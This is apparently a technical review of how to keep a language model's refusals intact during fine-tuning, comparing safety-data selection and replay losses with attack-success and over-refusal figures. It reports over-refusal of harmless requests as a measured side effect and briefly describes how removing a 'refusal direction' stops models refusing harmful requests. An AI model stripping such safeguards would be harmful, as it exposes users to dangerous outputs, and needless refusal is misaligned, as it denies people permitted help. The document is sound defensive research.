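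They fine-tuned a base Llama 2 7B model on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 50 examples of one type at a time. Over ten trials, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most, and helpfulness stayed about the same for every type. Bianchi and colleagues had reviewed this dataset by hand for safety, but needless refusals can pass such a review, and they may have contributed to the over-refusal that Bianchi and colleagues saw with larger amounts of the data.

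Pham and colleagues also used a language model to label each example with one or more categories of harm, then drew equal numbers from each. The table shows average harm scores on 700 harmful requests, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4. Without safety examples, the score was 2.37.

| Examples added | Share of task data | Random | Balanced by category | Balanced, refusals of harmful requests only |
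|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 0.75% | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 1.25% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 2.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

How the safety examples were selected mattered most when there were 100 to 150 of them. At 100, balancing alone barely helped, and nearly all the gain came from keeping only refusals. By 500, the differences between selection methods were within the margins of error. Using 250 random examples worked better than using 150 selected ones, so adding examples helped more than selecting them well. But over-refusal rose with the number of examples, which is a reason to prefer a small, well-chosen set.

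The abstract reports up to 41% less harm with only 0.05% more data, as does the abstract of another version of the study, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025). The 0.05% must be a mistake, because 0.05% of 20,000 is 10 examples and the smallest amount tested was 50. The 41% matches a variant that chose the 100 refusals (0.5%) most similar to labelled examples of each harm category and reduced the harm score from 2.37 to 1.39. That reduction is relative to using no safety data. A hundred random examples cut the score by 22%, and the variant's score was 24% lower than theirs. The variant did slightly worse with 150 examples (1.44), so luck probably contributed to its result with 100.

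The advantage also appeared in models that already refuse, but it was small. With 100 examples, Llama 3 Instruct scored 0.70 with balanced refusals and 0.83 with random examples. Qwen 2.5 Instruct scored 0.97 and 1.09, respectively.

Pham and colleagues also tried BeaverTails. They took about 3,000 pairs with unsafe answers and had GPT-4o mini replace each answer with a refusal, which cost about $0.70. The rewritten pairs gave a lower ASR at every size than random pairs labeled "safe". A developer can therefore keep the requests in BeaverTails and replace the answers.

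### Requests that the model still answers

Hard examples with requests the model would otherwise answer protect it better than easy ones with requests it already refuses. Zhang and colleagues found this in all three chat models they tested, using harmful requests from Aegis. They paired every request with the same refusal, "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request", so that wording could not affect the comparison.

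In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured difficulty more finely and also checked for side effects. They gave 5,000 disguised harmful requests to each of two Llama models and sampled 64 responses to each request. Three classifiers voted on whether each response was harmful. The researchers kept the requests that sometimes but not always drew harmful responses, which left 2,388 for the larger model. They then trained the model on either the hardest half or a random half of these requests, using its own safe responses as targets, and alternated these with benign contrast examples.

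| Model | Training examples | ASR on disguised requests | Refusals of harmless requests that look like attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Random half | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Hardest half | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (original model) | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Random half | 6.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Hardest half | 3.4% | 66.2% |

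The hardest half cut ASR by about three more points than the random half, but it added 14 to 19 points of over-refusal. The harder examples seem to have made the models refuse more real attacks, but also more harmless prompts that looked like attacks. Without the benign contrast examples, choosing the hardest half gave little or no benefit, because ASR was already close to zero. This experiment had no task data, so it tests which refusals are most useful to train on but does not test replay itself. The easy-versus-hard comparison in DataRx measured only ASR, so it could have missed a similar rise in over-refusal.

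### How DataRx ranks examples

DataRx scores each candidate using the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Sorting requests into easy and hard, by contrast, treats every unsafe response alike.

1. Collect two small reference sets, or anchors. Zhang and colleagues used 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 with harmful answers, taking five of each from 20 categories of harm.

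2. Run each anchor pair through the model and record the hidden state at the last token, at every layer. Average these within each set to get a refusal centre $C_r^l$ and a compliance centre $C_c^l$ for layer *l*.

3. For any request and response *d*, compare its hidden state $h^l(d)$ with the two centres:

$$s^l(d) = \cos\left(h^l(d), C_r^l\right) - \cos\left(h^l(d), C_c^l\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so a positive score means the pair looks more like a refusal. Averaging over all *L* layers gives the refusal score *R*(*d*) without having to decide which layer matters most.

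4. Put each candidate request *x* to the model and record its own response. Then subtract that response's score from the score of the dataset's response:

$$\text{gap}(x) = R(x, y_{\text{dataset}}) - R(x, y_{\text{model}})$$

5. Rank the candidates by this gap and keep the top *K*, where *K* is the number of examples the developer wants.

Three of the examples that the team prints show how the ranking works.

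| Request | Score of dataset's response | Score of model's response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to deface Mount Rushmore | 0.14 | −0.10 | 0.24 |
| How to rob the Louvre | 0.15 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| How to slip an insect into someone's food | −0.11 | 0.16 | −0.27 |

The Louvre example ranks low because the model already refuses, and the insect example ranks lower still because the dataset's answer is worse than the model's. The Mount Rushmore example ranks high, but the printed part of the model's response isn't especially harmful. It calls the question intriguing and then warns that defacing the monument is illegal. The method can therefore score a chatty warning as a weakness, and it probably favours blunt refusals to some extent. The top 100 responses also tended to be short.

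### What the ranking adds

The team compared DataRx with other ways of choosing or preparing the same number of examples. The table shows average ASR over the seven tasks, with safety examples equal to 1% of the task data.

| Safety examples | Llama 3: Aegis | Llama 3: BeaverTails | Qwen 2.5: Aegis | Qwen 2.5: BeaverTails | Mistral: Aegis | Mistral: BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 20.24% | 19.06% | 19.06% | 78.75% | 78.75% |
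| Random | 7.50% | 59.23% | 13.77% | 50.08% | 37.77% | 88.31% |
| Longest responses | 53.74% | 50.19% | 57.25% | 56.74% | 83.11% | 86.44% |
| Rewritten in the task's format | 6.07% | 20.46% | 9.59% | 17.69% | 30.14% | 72.59% |
| Refusals balanced by category | 6.04% | 27.89% | 5.65% | 22.65% | 32.90% | 71.72% |
| DataRx | 4.31% | 13.70% | 4.64% | 12.29% | 29.96% | 62.43% |

(Another table in the same paper gives Llama's DataRx results as 5.48% and 17.19%. The results for the individual tasks average to the lower figures shown here.)

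DataRx had the lowest ASR in all six columns, and task accuracy mostly stayed within two points. But the comparison with random examples overstates the benefit of the ranking, because DataRx also discards everything except refusals of harmful requests. The balanced method from Pham and colleagues applies the same filter, so it is a fairer comparison. DataRx beat it by only 1 to 3 points with Aegis, but by 9 to 14 points with BeaverTails.

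That larger gap suggests that a classifier alone did not clean BeaverTails well enough. Balanced "refusals" from BeaverTails left Llama and Qwen with a higher attack success rate than no safety data. The classifier may have let some bad answers through, or the refusals may have been too weak to help. DataRx ranks both kinds of example lower.

Comparing each response with the model's own also helped. When the team ranked examples only by the dataset's response, Llama's ASR with the top 100 was 3.36% for Aegis and 6.74% for BeaverTails. Using the gap lowered these to 0.67% and 3.22%. (These figures come from a separate test, so they don't match the table.)

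Mistral gave harmful answers to 65.5% of requests on one of the three benchmarks even before fine-tuning, and it remained the least safe of the three models with every method. Aegis examples chosen by DataRx still cut its average ASR from 78.75% to 29.96%, but they helped much less after training on code (81.92% to 68.32%) and translation (67.53% to 62.68%).

The team also varied the amount of safety data when fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Adding more random BeaverTails examples made the models less safe, as expected from a dataset full of harmful answers, and DataRx weakened this trend. A few Aegis examples reduced ASR sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the selected examples covered too few kinds of harm and the model learned them too narrowly. Another possibility is that a longer ranked list includes weaker examples,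 much as easy examples may have diluted hard ones in the GR-SAP sweep. Lower ASR generally came with more refusals on XSTest. The main comparison does not include over-refusal, so it is unclear how much of DataRx's advantage comes with more over-refusal.

### Matching the form of the task

A model can learn to refuse a harmful request in one form and still answer it in another. Bianchi and colleagues trained models on refusals of questions such as "How do I break into a house?", on refusals of instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house", or on an equal mix of the two. The models trained only on refusals of questions obeyed harmful instructions more often than the others. The mix worked well, so a buffer should contain both forms. The researchers caution that their test requests used only a few kinds of phrasing.

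They found a related problem in testing. When asked "Do you think that" followed by a hateful claim, even the model trained without safety examples usually gave a safe answer, but it would still write in support of the same claim when instructed to. A safety test made only of questions can therefore miss this behavior.

Task data often follow a fixed template, such as a question with lettered options, that ordinary safety examples don't share. *Do as I do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) proposed a remedy called Paraphrase, in which a second language model rewrites the safety examples to match the format and style of sampled task data. The rewritten examples should keep the harmful request and the refusal, so that fine-tuning trains the model to refuse harmful requests in the task's format too.

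The method worked very well on data that the researchers had altered to weaken refusals, for example by telling the model to act as an absolutely obedient agent. With Llama 2 7B Chat and PIQA, the test of everyday physical reasoning, rewritten examples at a rate of 1% kept ASR below 5% in most cases. In the hardest case, unmodified examples left ASR at 40% or more at every rate up to 50%. With GPT-3.5 and the obedient-agent data, ASR was 55.96% without safety examples. At a rate of 10%, unmodified examples reduced it to 23.85% and rewritten ones reduced it to zero.

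Unmodified examples could even make the model less safe. On a version of PIQA that combined three altered formats, they raised the attack success rate on one test from 7.50% to 27.88%, while rewritten examples reduced it to zero.

These results are less relevant to a developer with honest data. In the same experiments, fine-tuning in the usual task formats did not raise ASR, so Paraphrase had no damage to prevent. Zhang and colleagues' results are the better guide here. They saw considerable damage from ordinary task data, probably because they used a high learning rate and, in Mistral, a model with weaker refusals. With Aegis, rewriting random examples in the task's format lowered ASR by 1.4 points for Llama, 4.2 for Qwen and 7.6 for Mistral. None of that reduction came from the coding task, where rewriting left Llama's ASR unchanged and raised Qwen's and Mistral's.

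With BeaverTails, rewriting had a much larger effect, reducing Llama's ASR from 59.23% to 20.46%. A change of format alone seems unlikely to explain this drop. The Llama 2 model that did the rewriting may have replaced some harmful answers with refusals. Even so, the result was no better than using no safety examples.

Paraphrase also has drawbacks. Eiras and colleagues found that it usually led to more refusals on XSTest than the alternatives, though fewer than the original model made. A developer must also redo the paraphrasing for each new task format. Paraphrase is most worthwhile when the task has a rigid template and users could put a harmful request into it.

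### Why long examples can backfire

In DataRx's tests with Aegis, mixing in the longest responses left all three models less safe than using no safety data, even though long, detailed answers often make good examples in ordinary instruction training. Llama's ASR was 53.74% with the longest responses, compared with 7.50% with random ones.

Zhang and colleagues point out that refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens, so extra length adds little. That would explain why long responses fail to help, but not why they do so much harm. A simpler explanation is that refusals are short, so the longest responses in a dataset that mixes good and bad answers tend to be the ones that carry out the request. Consistent with this, Eiras and colleagues used the 100 longest examples from Bianchi's dataset, which people had reviewed, and found that they generally reduced harm.

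A selection method can also be biased towards long requests. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* describes choosing requests to cover as many safety-related features as possible. A feature is a pattern in a model's hidden states that represents something recognisable, such as fraud or biological weapons. Long requests activate more features, so the method picks them first unless it divides each request's feature count by its number of words. Training on requests chosen without this correction made the model better at resisting disguised attacks but worse on simple harmful questions. After the correction, a 17-word question about getting away with corporate fraud ranked 8th, while a 212-word request that repeated the same violent theme ranked 18,773rd.

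### Screening a candidate dataset

A developer who has found a public safety dataset can check it in the following order. The easier checks come first, and they remove the examples most likely to do harm.

1. Find out what the dataset is for, and remove every pair that carries an "unsafe" label. Then read 50 random pairs from what remains. If 10% of the answers are harmful, the chance of seeing none in 50 is about 0.5%.

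2. Remove repeated requests and any that also appear in the safety tests. BeaverTails has only 16,851 different questions among its 333,963 labelled pairs, so a random sample can be less varied than it looks.

3. Sort the pairs into the four types that Pham and colleagues used. Keep the refusals of harmful requests and discard the needless refusals. Where a harmful request has a bad or evasive answer, keep the request and write a refusal for it. Set aside the helpful answers to harmless requests, which may serve as benign contrast examples.

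4. Check by hand that the remaining refusals really refuse, especially the longest ones. Don't use length as a measure of quality.

5. Put each request to the model about ten times before fine-tuning, and note how often it gives a harmful answer. One try is not enough. A request that succeeds 10% of the time looks easy in nine single tries out of ten, while ten tries expose it about 65% of the time. Favour the requests that succeed at least once, or rank the candidates with DataRx if hidden states are available.

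6. Spread the selection over categories of harm. Include malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, where Qi and colleagues saw refusals weaken most.

7. Include both questions and instructions, and short as well as long requests. If the task has a fixed template, rewrite some of the examples to match it and check the new answers, since the rewriting model can introduce mistakes.

8. Fine-tune once with no safety examples, once with a random sample of the screened data and once with the final selection, using the same number of examples in the last two runs. Measure ASR and over-refusal each time. If the random sample does worse than no safety examples, the dataset still contains bad answers, and the developer should go back to step 3. If the final selection does no better than the random sample, the simpler method is good enough.

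## Training on refusals or matching the original model's outputs

After choosing the safety examples, a developer has to decide how to train the model on them. One option is to make the written refusals more probable, which usually leaves the model refusing more than it originally did. The other is to train the model to match the output scores it gave before fine-tuning, which keeps it about as safe or unsafe as it was.

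### Three losses

Supervised replay also goes by the name experience replay (ER). It applies the ordinary fine-tuning loss to the safe responses in the buffer. Dark experience replay (DER) is the best-known form of logit distillation. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token, before a final step turns the scores into probabilities. The developer runs the original model over each stored request and response and saves its logits at every position in the response. Fine-tuning then penalises the squared difference between the saved logits and the current ones. DER++ uses both penalties. One formula covers all three:

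$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_\theta(x,y) - z \rVert^2\right]$$

Here *x* is a stored request, *y* is its stored response, *h* is the current logits, and *z* is the saved logits. The averages are over the buffer. ER has α = 0, DER has β = 0, and DER++ has both above zero.

Suppose the buffer pairs a harmful request with a response that begins "I cannot", and the original model begins its answer with "I" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time. Under ER, the loss on that first token starts at −log 0.6, or 0.51, and falls until the probability of "I" reaches 100%. Under DER, the loss is zero at 60% and grows if the probability moves in either direction. If task training has cut the probability to 30%, ER pushes it towards 100%, while DER pushes it back to 60%. If the probability has risen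 to 90%, DER pushes it back down.

DER++ falls in between. Its combined loss is lowest at about 72% when both weights are 1 and the squared error is averaged over the two possible tokens. But a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and averaging over all of them makes the DER penalty on any single token tiny. In a vocabulary of 32,000, raising one token's logit by 5 adds 25/32,000 to the loss, less than 0.001. DER++ can therefore end up much closer to ER, even with equal weights.

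DER comes from image recognition. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) stored logits instead of labels because a full set of scores holds more information, such as how much a handwritten 2 looks like a 3. They saved the logits while the network was still learning, so some were poor, and DER++ added the true labels to compensate. Someone fine-tuning a chat model can avoid this problem by saving all the logits before training starts. But the chat model's original outputs may be unsafe, so DER++ can use written refusals as the labels to correct them.

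An older method, *Learning without Forgetting* (LwF), needs no buffer. It records the original network's outputs on the new task's data and trains the network to keep producing them while it learns the task. Li and Hoiem (2016) warned that the new data may be a poor sample of the old task. This is a clear risk for refusals when the new data consists of maths problems, which contain no harmful requests.

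### DER on a model that refused well

Alssum and colleagues compared six methods on the Llama 2 7B model that they had trained to refuse. They fine-tuned it for three passes on 5,000 GSM8K maths problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python coding examples. The safety buffers were 5% the size of the task data. The ASR figures are averages over three sets of harmful requests, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 scored the responses.

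| Method | Maths: ASR | Maths: score | Reviews: ASR | Reviews: score | Code: ASR | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
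| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

DER, Refresh Learning and A-GEM use stored safety examples, and all kept ASR below 2%. Refresh Learning replays the examples and takes a small "unlearning" step before each update. A-GEM changes any task update that would increase the loss on them. The other methods work without stored examples. EWC penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for refusals, and MagMax merges the weights of the safety-trained and task-trained models after training. Alssum and colleagues adapted LwF to match the model's last hidden states instead of its outputs.

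DER lowered task performance only slightly. The gap on code was three of the test's 164 problems, and the 2.8-point gap on maths is within the margin of error for 500 problems.

Alssum and colleagues left ordinary ER (plain mixing) out of their clean-data comparison. They tested it only on task data with 10% harmful examples, where ASR was 5.8% for maths, 6.4% for reviews and 7.2% for code, compared with 2.3%, 5.9% and 1.7% for DER. Ordinary ER at 5% gives refusals a weight of only about 0.05, so the gap may be due more to weight than to the kind of loss.

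They measured over-refusal in the same partly harmful runs, averaging over XSTest and two versions of OR-Bench, and included Lisa from their buffer-size test.

| Method | Maths | Reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| DER | 14.4% | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| Lisa | 18.0% | 8.5% | 23.5% |
| LwF | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

DER appears to cause many needless refusals when compared with the unprotected model, but that model refused almost nothing, harmful or harmless. The useful comparison would be with the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, for which Alssum and colleagues give no figure. DER may have added needless refusals or only preserved the ones already there.

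LwF has the best numbers in that table, but it failed when the task data contained more harmful examples. At 10%, 20% and 30% harmful data, its ASR on the maths task was 2.7%, 55.6% and 59.9%, while DER's was 2.3%, 3.5% and 4.8%. Without protection, ASR was 76.7%, 83.3% and 84.8%. Alssum and colleagues point to earlier findings that distillation works poorly when the new data differ greatly from what the original model learned. The lack of a buffer probably matters too, since the only harmful requests in LwF's training data come with harmful answers. Even LwF's good result at 10% is doubtful, because its ASR and task score there are identical to its results on clean data for both maths and reviews, which may be a copying error.

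DER also worked well on two other model families. After fine-tuning on maths, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B had ASRs of 7.1% and 4.0% with DER, 12.5% and 11.1% with LwF, and 83.7% and 78.8% without protection. LwF also cut Mistral's maths score from 49.8% to 36.6%.

### Separating the two losses

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared fine-tuning with neither the ER nor the DER loss, with each alone, and with both (DER++). They fine-tuned each model on three tasks in a row, with 5,000 examples per task: writing Python code, summarising German news and answering science questions. At every task they added the same 500 replay examples: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers. They kept only harmful requests that the original model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The responses for ER came from the public dataset WildJailbreak, not from the model itself.

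The run with neither loss used different batches from the others and made 936 updates per task instead of 1,032. To check whether this mattered, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added a control in which the replay examples stayed in the batches but contributed nothing to the loss. Average ASR changed by at most 3.3 points and over-refusal by at most 2.9, far less than the main effects of replay.

The Mistral and Llama figures below are averages over three task orders, and the Gemma figures come from one.

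| Model | Training | ASR | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| | No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| | ER | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
| | DER | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| | DER++ | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original model | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| | No replay | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| | ER | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
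| | DER | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| | DER++ | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Original model | 2.1% | 79.0% | 16.0% |
| | No replay | 15.4% | 60.6% | 18.0% |
| | ER | 1.2% | 91.6% | 26.8% |
| | DER | 2.1% | 82.4% | 17.2% |
| | DER++ | 2.5% | 78.6% | 16.8% |

ER made Mistral much safer than the original model, but it also made Mistral refuse two-thirds of the OR-Bench-Hard requests, about five times as many as before. DER undid the damage from fine-tuning but changed little else, so Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests.

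The size of ER's effect on Mistral is surprising because the buffer contained only harmful requests that Mistral already refused, and earlier experiments suggested that such easy examples add little. But a model that refuses a request when tested may still assign the refusal a probability well below 100%, which ER keeps raising. The new wording may also have mattered, since the easy examples in the GR-SAP experiments used the model's own answers, so training on them had less to change.

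The drawback of DER is clearest with Llama. Fine-tuning without replay made the model much less safe but cut its needless refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 72.4% to 11.1%. DER restored safety but also raised needless refusals to 74.9%. On XSTest, where the original Llama did well, DER left refusals at 4.5%, while ER raised them to 24.9%.

The Gemma results follow the same pattern, but the original model was already so safe that the ASR differences mean little. ER and DER differ by two answers out of 240. They differ more clearly in over-refusal, which rises on OR-Bench-Hard by 12.6 points with ER and 3.4 with DER.

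The same contrast appeared in several checks. Across three random seeds with one task order, Mistral's average ASR was 1.1% with ER and 45.4% with DER. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, Mistral's ASR was 35.8% before fine-tuning, zero with ER and 30.3% with DER. Task scores hardly differed. Mistral's final score for code, which measures similarity to a reference answer, was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, up from 9.8 before fine-tuning. A developer who looked only at the task score could not tell a model that refuses 4% of OR-Bench-Hard from one that refuses 66%.

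Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's version of ER gave the replayed examples about ten times the weight they would have had if shuffled into the task data. Shuffling them in may therefore produce less over-refusal than the table shows, but also less safety. They did not try other weights or buffer sizes, though in a small side test, an equal split of harmful and harmless requests reduced Mistral's over-refusal.

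### What happens when both losses apply

If ER and DER worked independently, DER++ would add their effects together. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this by comparing ER's effect with and without DER. For Mistral's ASR, the calculation is

$$(7.1 - 46.7) - (1.0 - 69.6) = -39.6 + 68.6 = +29.0 \text{ points}$$

ER lowered ASR by 68.6 points when used alone but by only 39.6 points when DER was already in use. This difference, called the interaction, is +29.0 points. For Llama, it is +33.6 points.

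Most of this interaction arises because ASR cannot fall below zero, not because the losses work against each other. Subtracting ER's full 68.6-point reduction from DER's 46.7% would give Mistral an impossible ASR of −21.9%, so even a DER++ model that never gave a harmful answer would have shown an interaction of +21.9 points. For Llama, the minimum possible interaction was +32.2 points, and the observed one was +33.6. Comparing ER with and without DER is more informative. Adding DER raised Mistral's ASR from 1.0% to 7.1% and left Llama's about the same.

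If the separate effects of ER and DER simply added together, models trained with DER++ would refuse 33.1% of XSTest's harmless requests on Mistral and 25.9% on Llama. The actual rates were 17.3% and 10.5%, so DER cancelled much of the over-refusal that ER caused on XSTest. DER helped less on the harder requests in OR-Bench-Hard, where Mistral's refusal rate fell only from 66.4% to 60.5%.

One possible reason is that DER++ averages its penalty over the vocabulary, so it penalizes a large increase in the score of a single refusal token very little and a broad change in the model's outputs more. DER may therefore limit the side effects of ER without stopping the refusals. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it would not explain why the benefit was so much smaller on OR-Bench-Hard.

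### Why DER looks strong in one study and weak in the other

After fine-tuning with DER, Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 0.5% on one study's maths task, while Mistral had a rate of 46.7% in the other study. The rates differ mainly because the two models started from very different levels of safety, which DER preserves.

The best evidence comes from comparisons within the second study, which used the same training procedure for every model. With DER, ASR fell from 52.1% to 46.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 4.9% for Llama, and stayed at 2.1% for Gemma.

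Alssum and colleagues do not report how safe their Llama 2 model was before they fine-tuned it on film reviews. But it had just been trained on 5,000 refusals, and its ASR was only 6.2% after fine-tuning with no protection. Since fine-tuning usually raises ASR, the model's ASR was probably no higher than 6.2% beforehand.

Both studies tested Mistral, which allows a rough check. Alssum and colleagues gave a base Mistral model their own refusal training before fine-tuning it with DER, which left it with an ASR of 7.1%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the developer's chat version, which answered half of the harmful requests even before they fine-tuned it. The studies also used different judges, test requests and learning rates, which could easily explain a gap of a few percentage points but probably not one of forty.

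This suggests another option for a developer whose original model is unsafe. They could first train it on refusals and benign contrast examples, check the result, and save the improved model's logits. DER would then preserve the better behaviour during task training. Alssum and colleagues did much the same, although they did the safety training as part of their set-up rather than to repair an unsafe model.

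### The refusal direction

Some researchers have tried to protect refusals by preserving a pattern inside the model. To find it, they average the model's hidden states over a set of harmful requests and subtract the average over a set of harmless ones. The result is called the refusal direction:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that removing this direction from the hidden states of 13 open models nearly stopped them from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If refusals depend on one direction, preserving it during fine-tuning should keep the model safe.

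To test this idea, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado extracted the direction from the original model and from each fine-tuned model, then measured the cosine similarity between the original model's direction and each fine-tuned model's. They also removed each model's own direction and counted how many of its refusals disappeared on 60 harmful requests that they had not used to find the direction.

| Model | Training | Similarity to original direction | ASR | Refusals lost when the direction is removed |
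|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Original model | 1.000 | 52.1% | 42% |
| | No replay | 0.737 | 69.6% | −29% |
| | ER | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% |
| | DER | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% |
| | DER++ | 0.960 | 7.1% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original model | 1.000 | 5.8% | 69% |
| | No replay | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| | ER | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| | DER | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |
| | DER++ | 0.992 | 1.4% | 54% |

(The negative figure means that refusals increased slightly. Mistral without replay refused only about 15% of these requests to begin with, so a small change looks large.)

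Similarity to the original direction did not predict ASR. On Mistral, fine-tuning turned the direction by almost the same amount with ER as without replay, but the model answered 1.0% of harmful requests with ER and 69.6% without replay. DER and DER++ both kept the direction nearly unchanged, but their ASRs differed by almost 40 points.

The mismatch arises because the similarity score measures how much the direction has changed, which doesn't show whether the model became better or worse. The direction also describes how the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but not how readily it refuses, so two models with the same direction can start refusing at different points along it.

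Small differences in similarity between refusal directions don't mean much. In *RAS* (2026), directions built from different sets of requests on the same Llama model had an average similarity of 0.94. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the same requests throughout, which should reduce this variation, but the gap between their similarities of 0.976 and 0.960 is too small to explain a large difference in behaviour.

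Llama's refusals after ER are harder to explain. Removing the direction eliminated only 6% of them, compared with 71% after DER. ER may have taught Llama to refuse in some other way, or the direction may have moved to another layer, since the researchers examined only one layer per model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) provides independent evidence that removing one direction does not always stop all refusals. It reports that removing a safety direction from three models nearly stopped refusals on standard harmful requests, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in categories that they decline for reasons other than safety.

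Other experiments seem to support preserving the refusal direction. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) penalized changes in how far each hidden state extends along the direction, applying the penalty strongly at the start of training. Fine-tuning on reasoning problems and general instructions raised the ASR of Llama 2's chat version from 6.12% to 61.18% without the penalty and to 20.49% with it. When 1,000 safety examples were added to the training data, the ASR was 35.27% without the penalty and 12.88% with it.

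*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found a similar pattern in models fine-tuned on harmful code. A related direction inside the models turned by 54.4 degrees on average without a defence, and by 20.4 degrees with the paper's proposed defence. The defence also restored 63% to 83% of the lost probability that the models would open with a refusal.

These results fit the same explanation as DER's. Llama 2 was very safe at the start, so keeping it close to its original state also kept it safe. When Du and colleagues tried the penalty with safety examples on Qwen2, its ASR started at 18.91% and ended at 17.58%. Preserving the direction is reasonable in a model that already refuses well, but a developer still needs to measure the refusals themselves.

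### Matching some outputs and not others

DER normally matches every token's logit, though most of the vocabulary has nothing to do with refusing. Newer methods focus on the tokens most relevant to safety. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) keeps the logits of words from the model's usual refusals near their original values during fine-tuning. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), matching only safety-related tokens gave a lower ASR on every dataset than matching the whole vocabulary. This may be because averaging over thousands of irrelevant tokens weakens the penalty. Both methods still try to preserve the original model's behavior, so they are best suited to a model that was safe to begin with.

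A developer can also use a different loss for each kind of request. A supervised loss raises the probability of refusing harmful requests, while a matching loss keeps the model's outputs close to its original ones on harmless requests. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. Compared with using the supervised loss for both kinds of request, it lowered an average that combined three harm rates with the XSTest refusal rate from 29.65% to 26.4%, and raised reasoning accuracy from 43.97% to 45.5%.

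That is a modest gain on one very small model, and the experiment repaired safety without teaching a separate task. The idea still addresses the main weakness of each loss in the Mistral experiment, where DER preserved harmful answers and ER spread refusals to harmless requests.

The harmless half of the data is essential to keep the model from refusing harmless requests. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) used the same pair of losses on Qwen3-8B but also tested training on refusals alone. Training only on refusals of political manipulation requests cut unsafe answers on three general safety tests from 26.26% to 0.14%, but it raised refusals of XSTest's harmless requests from 2% to 74%.

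### Choosing a loss from the original model's scores

The original model's ASR and over-refusal rate are the best guide to which loss to try first. A rate is "low" if it is within the developer's limit for the finished model and "high" if it is above that limit.

| Original ASR | Original over-refusal | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | DER, which should keep both near their original levels |
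| High | Low | DER++, or supervised refusals with matching on harmless requests |
| Low | High | Supervised training on helpful answers to harmless requests, with DER on the harmful ones |
| High | High | New safety training with both kinds of request, then DER from the improved model |

The evidence for the top row is the strongest, because DER kept safe models safe in both studies. The advice to use DER++ on a model with high ASR and low over-refusal is based mainly on the Mistral experiment, and a developer who follows it should expect over-refusal to rise. The advice for models with high over-refusal is an inference from how the losses work. Neither ER nor DER lowered Llama's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard below their original level, so the model needs some training that directly rewards helpful answers.

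A model can also fall in different rows depending on the test. Llama 3 refused 4.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest and 72.4% of those in OR-Bench-Hard. The developer should give more weight to the test whose requests are more like those the model's users will make.

A fine-tuning service that accepts only written examples allows ER but not DER. An open model allows both, but the logits saved for DER can take up a lot of space. For 500 responses of 100 tokens each and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, this is roughly 13 gigabytes at two bytes per logit. López-Ávila and colleagues avoided storing the logits by computing them during training, briefly switching off the LoRA correction to recover the original model.
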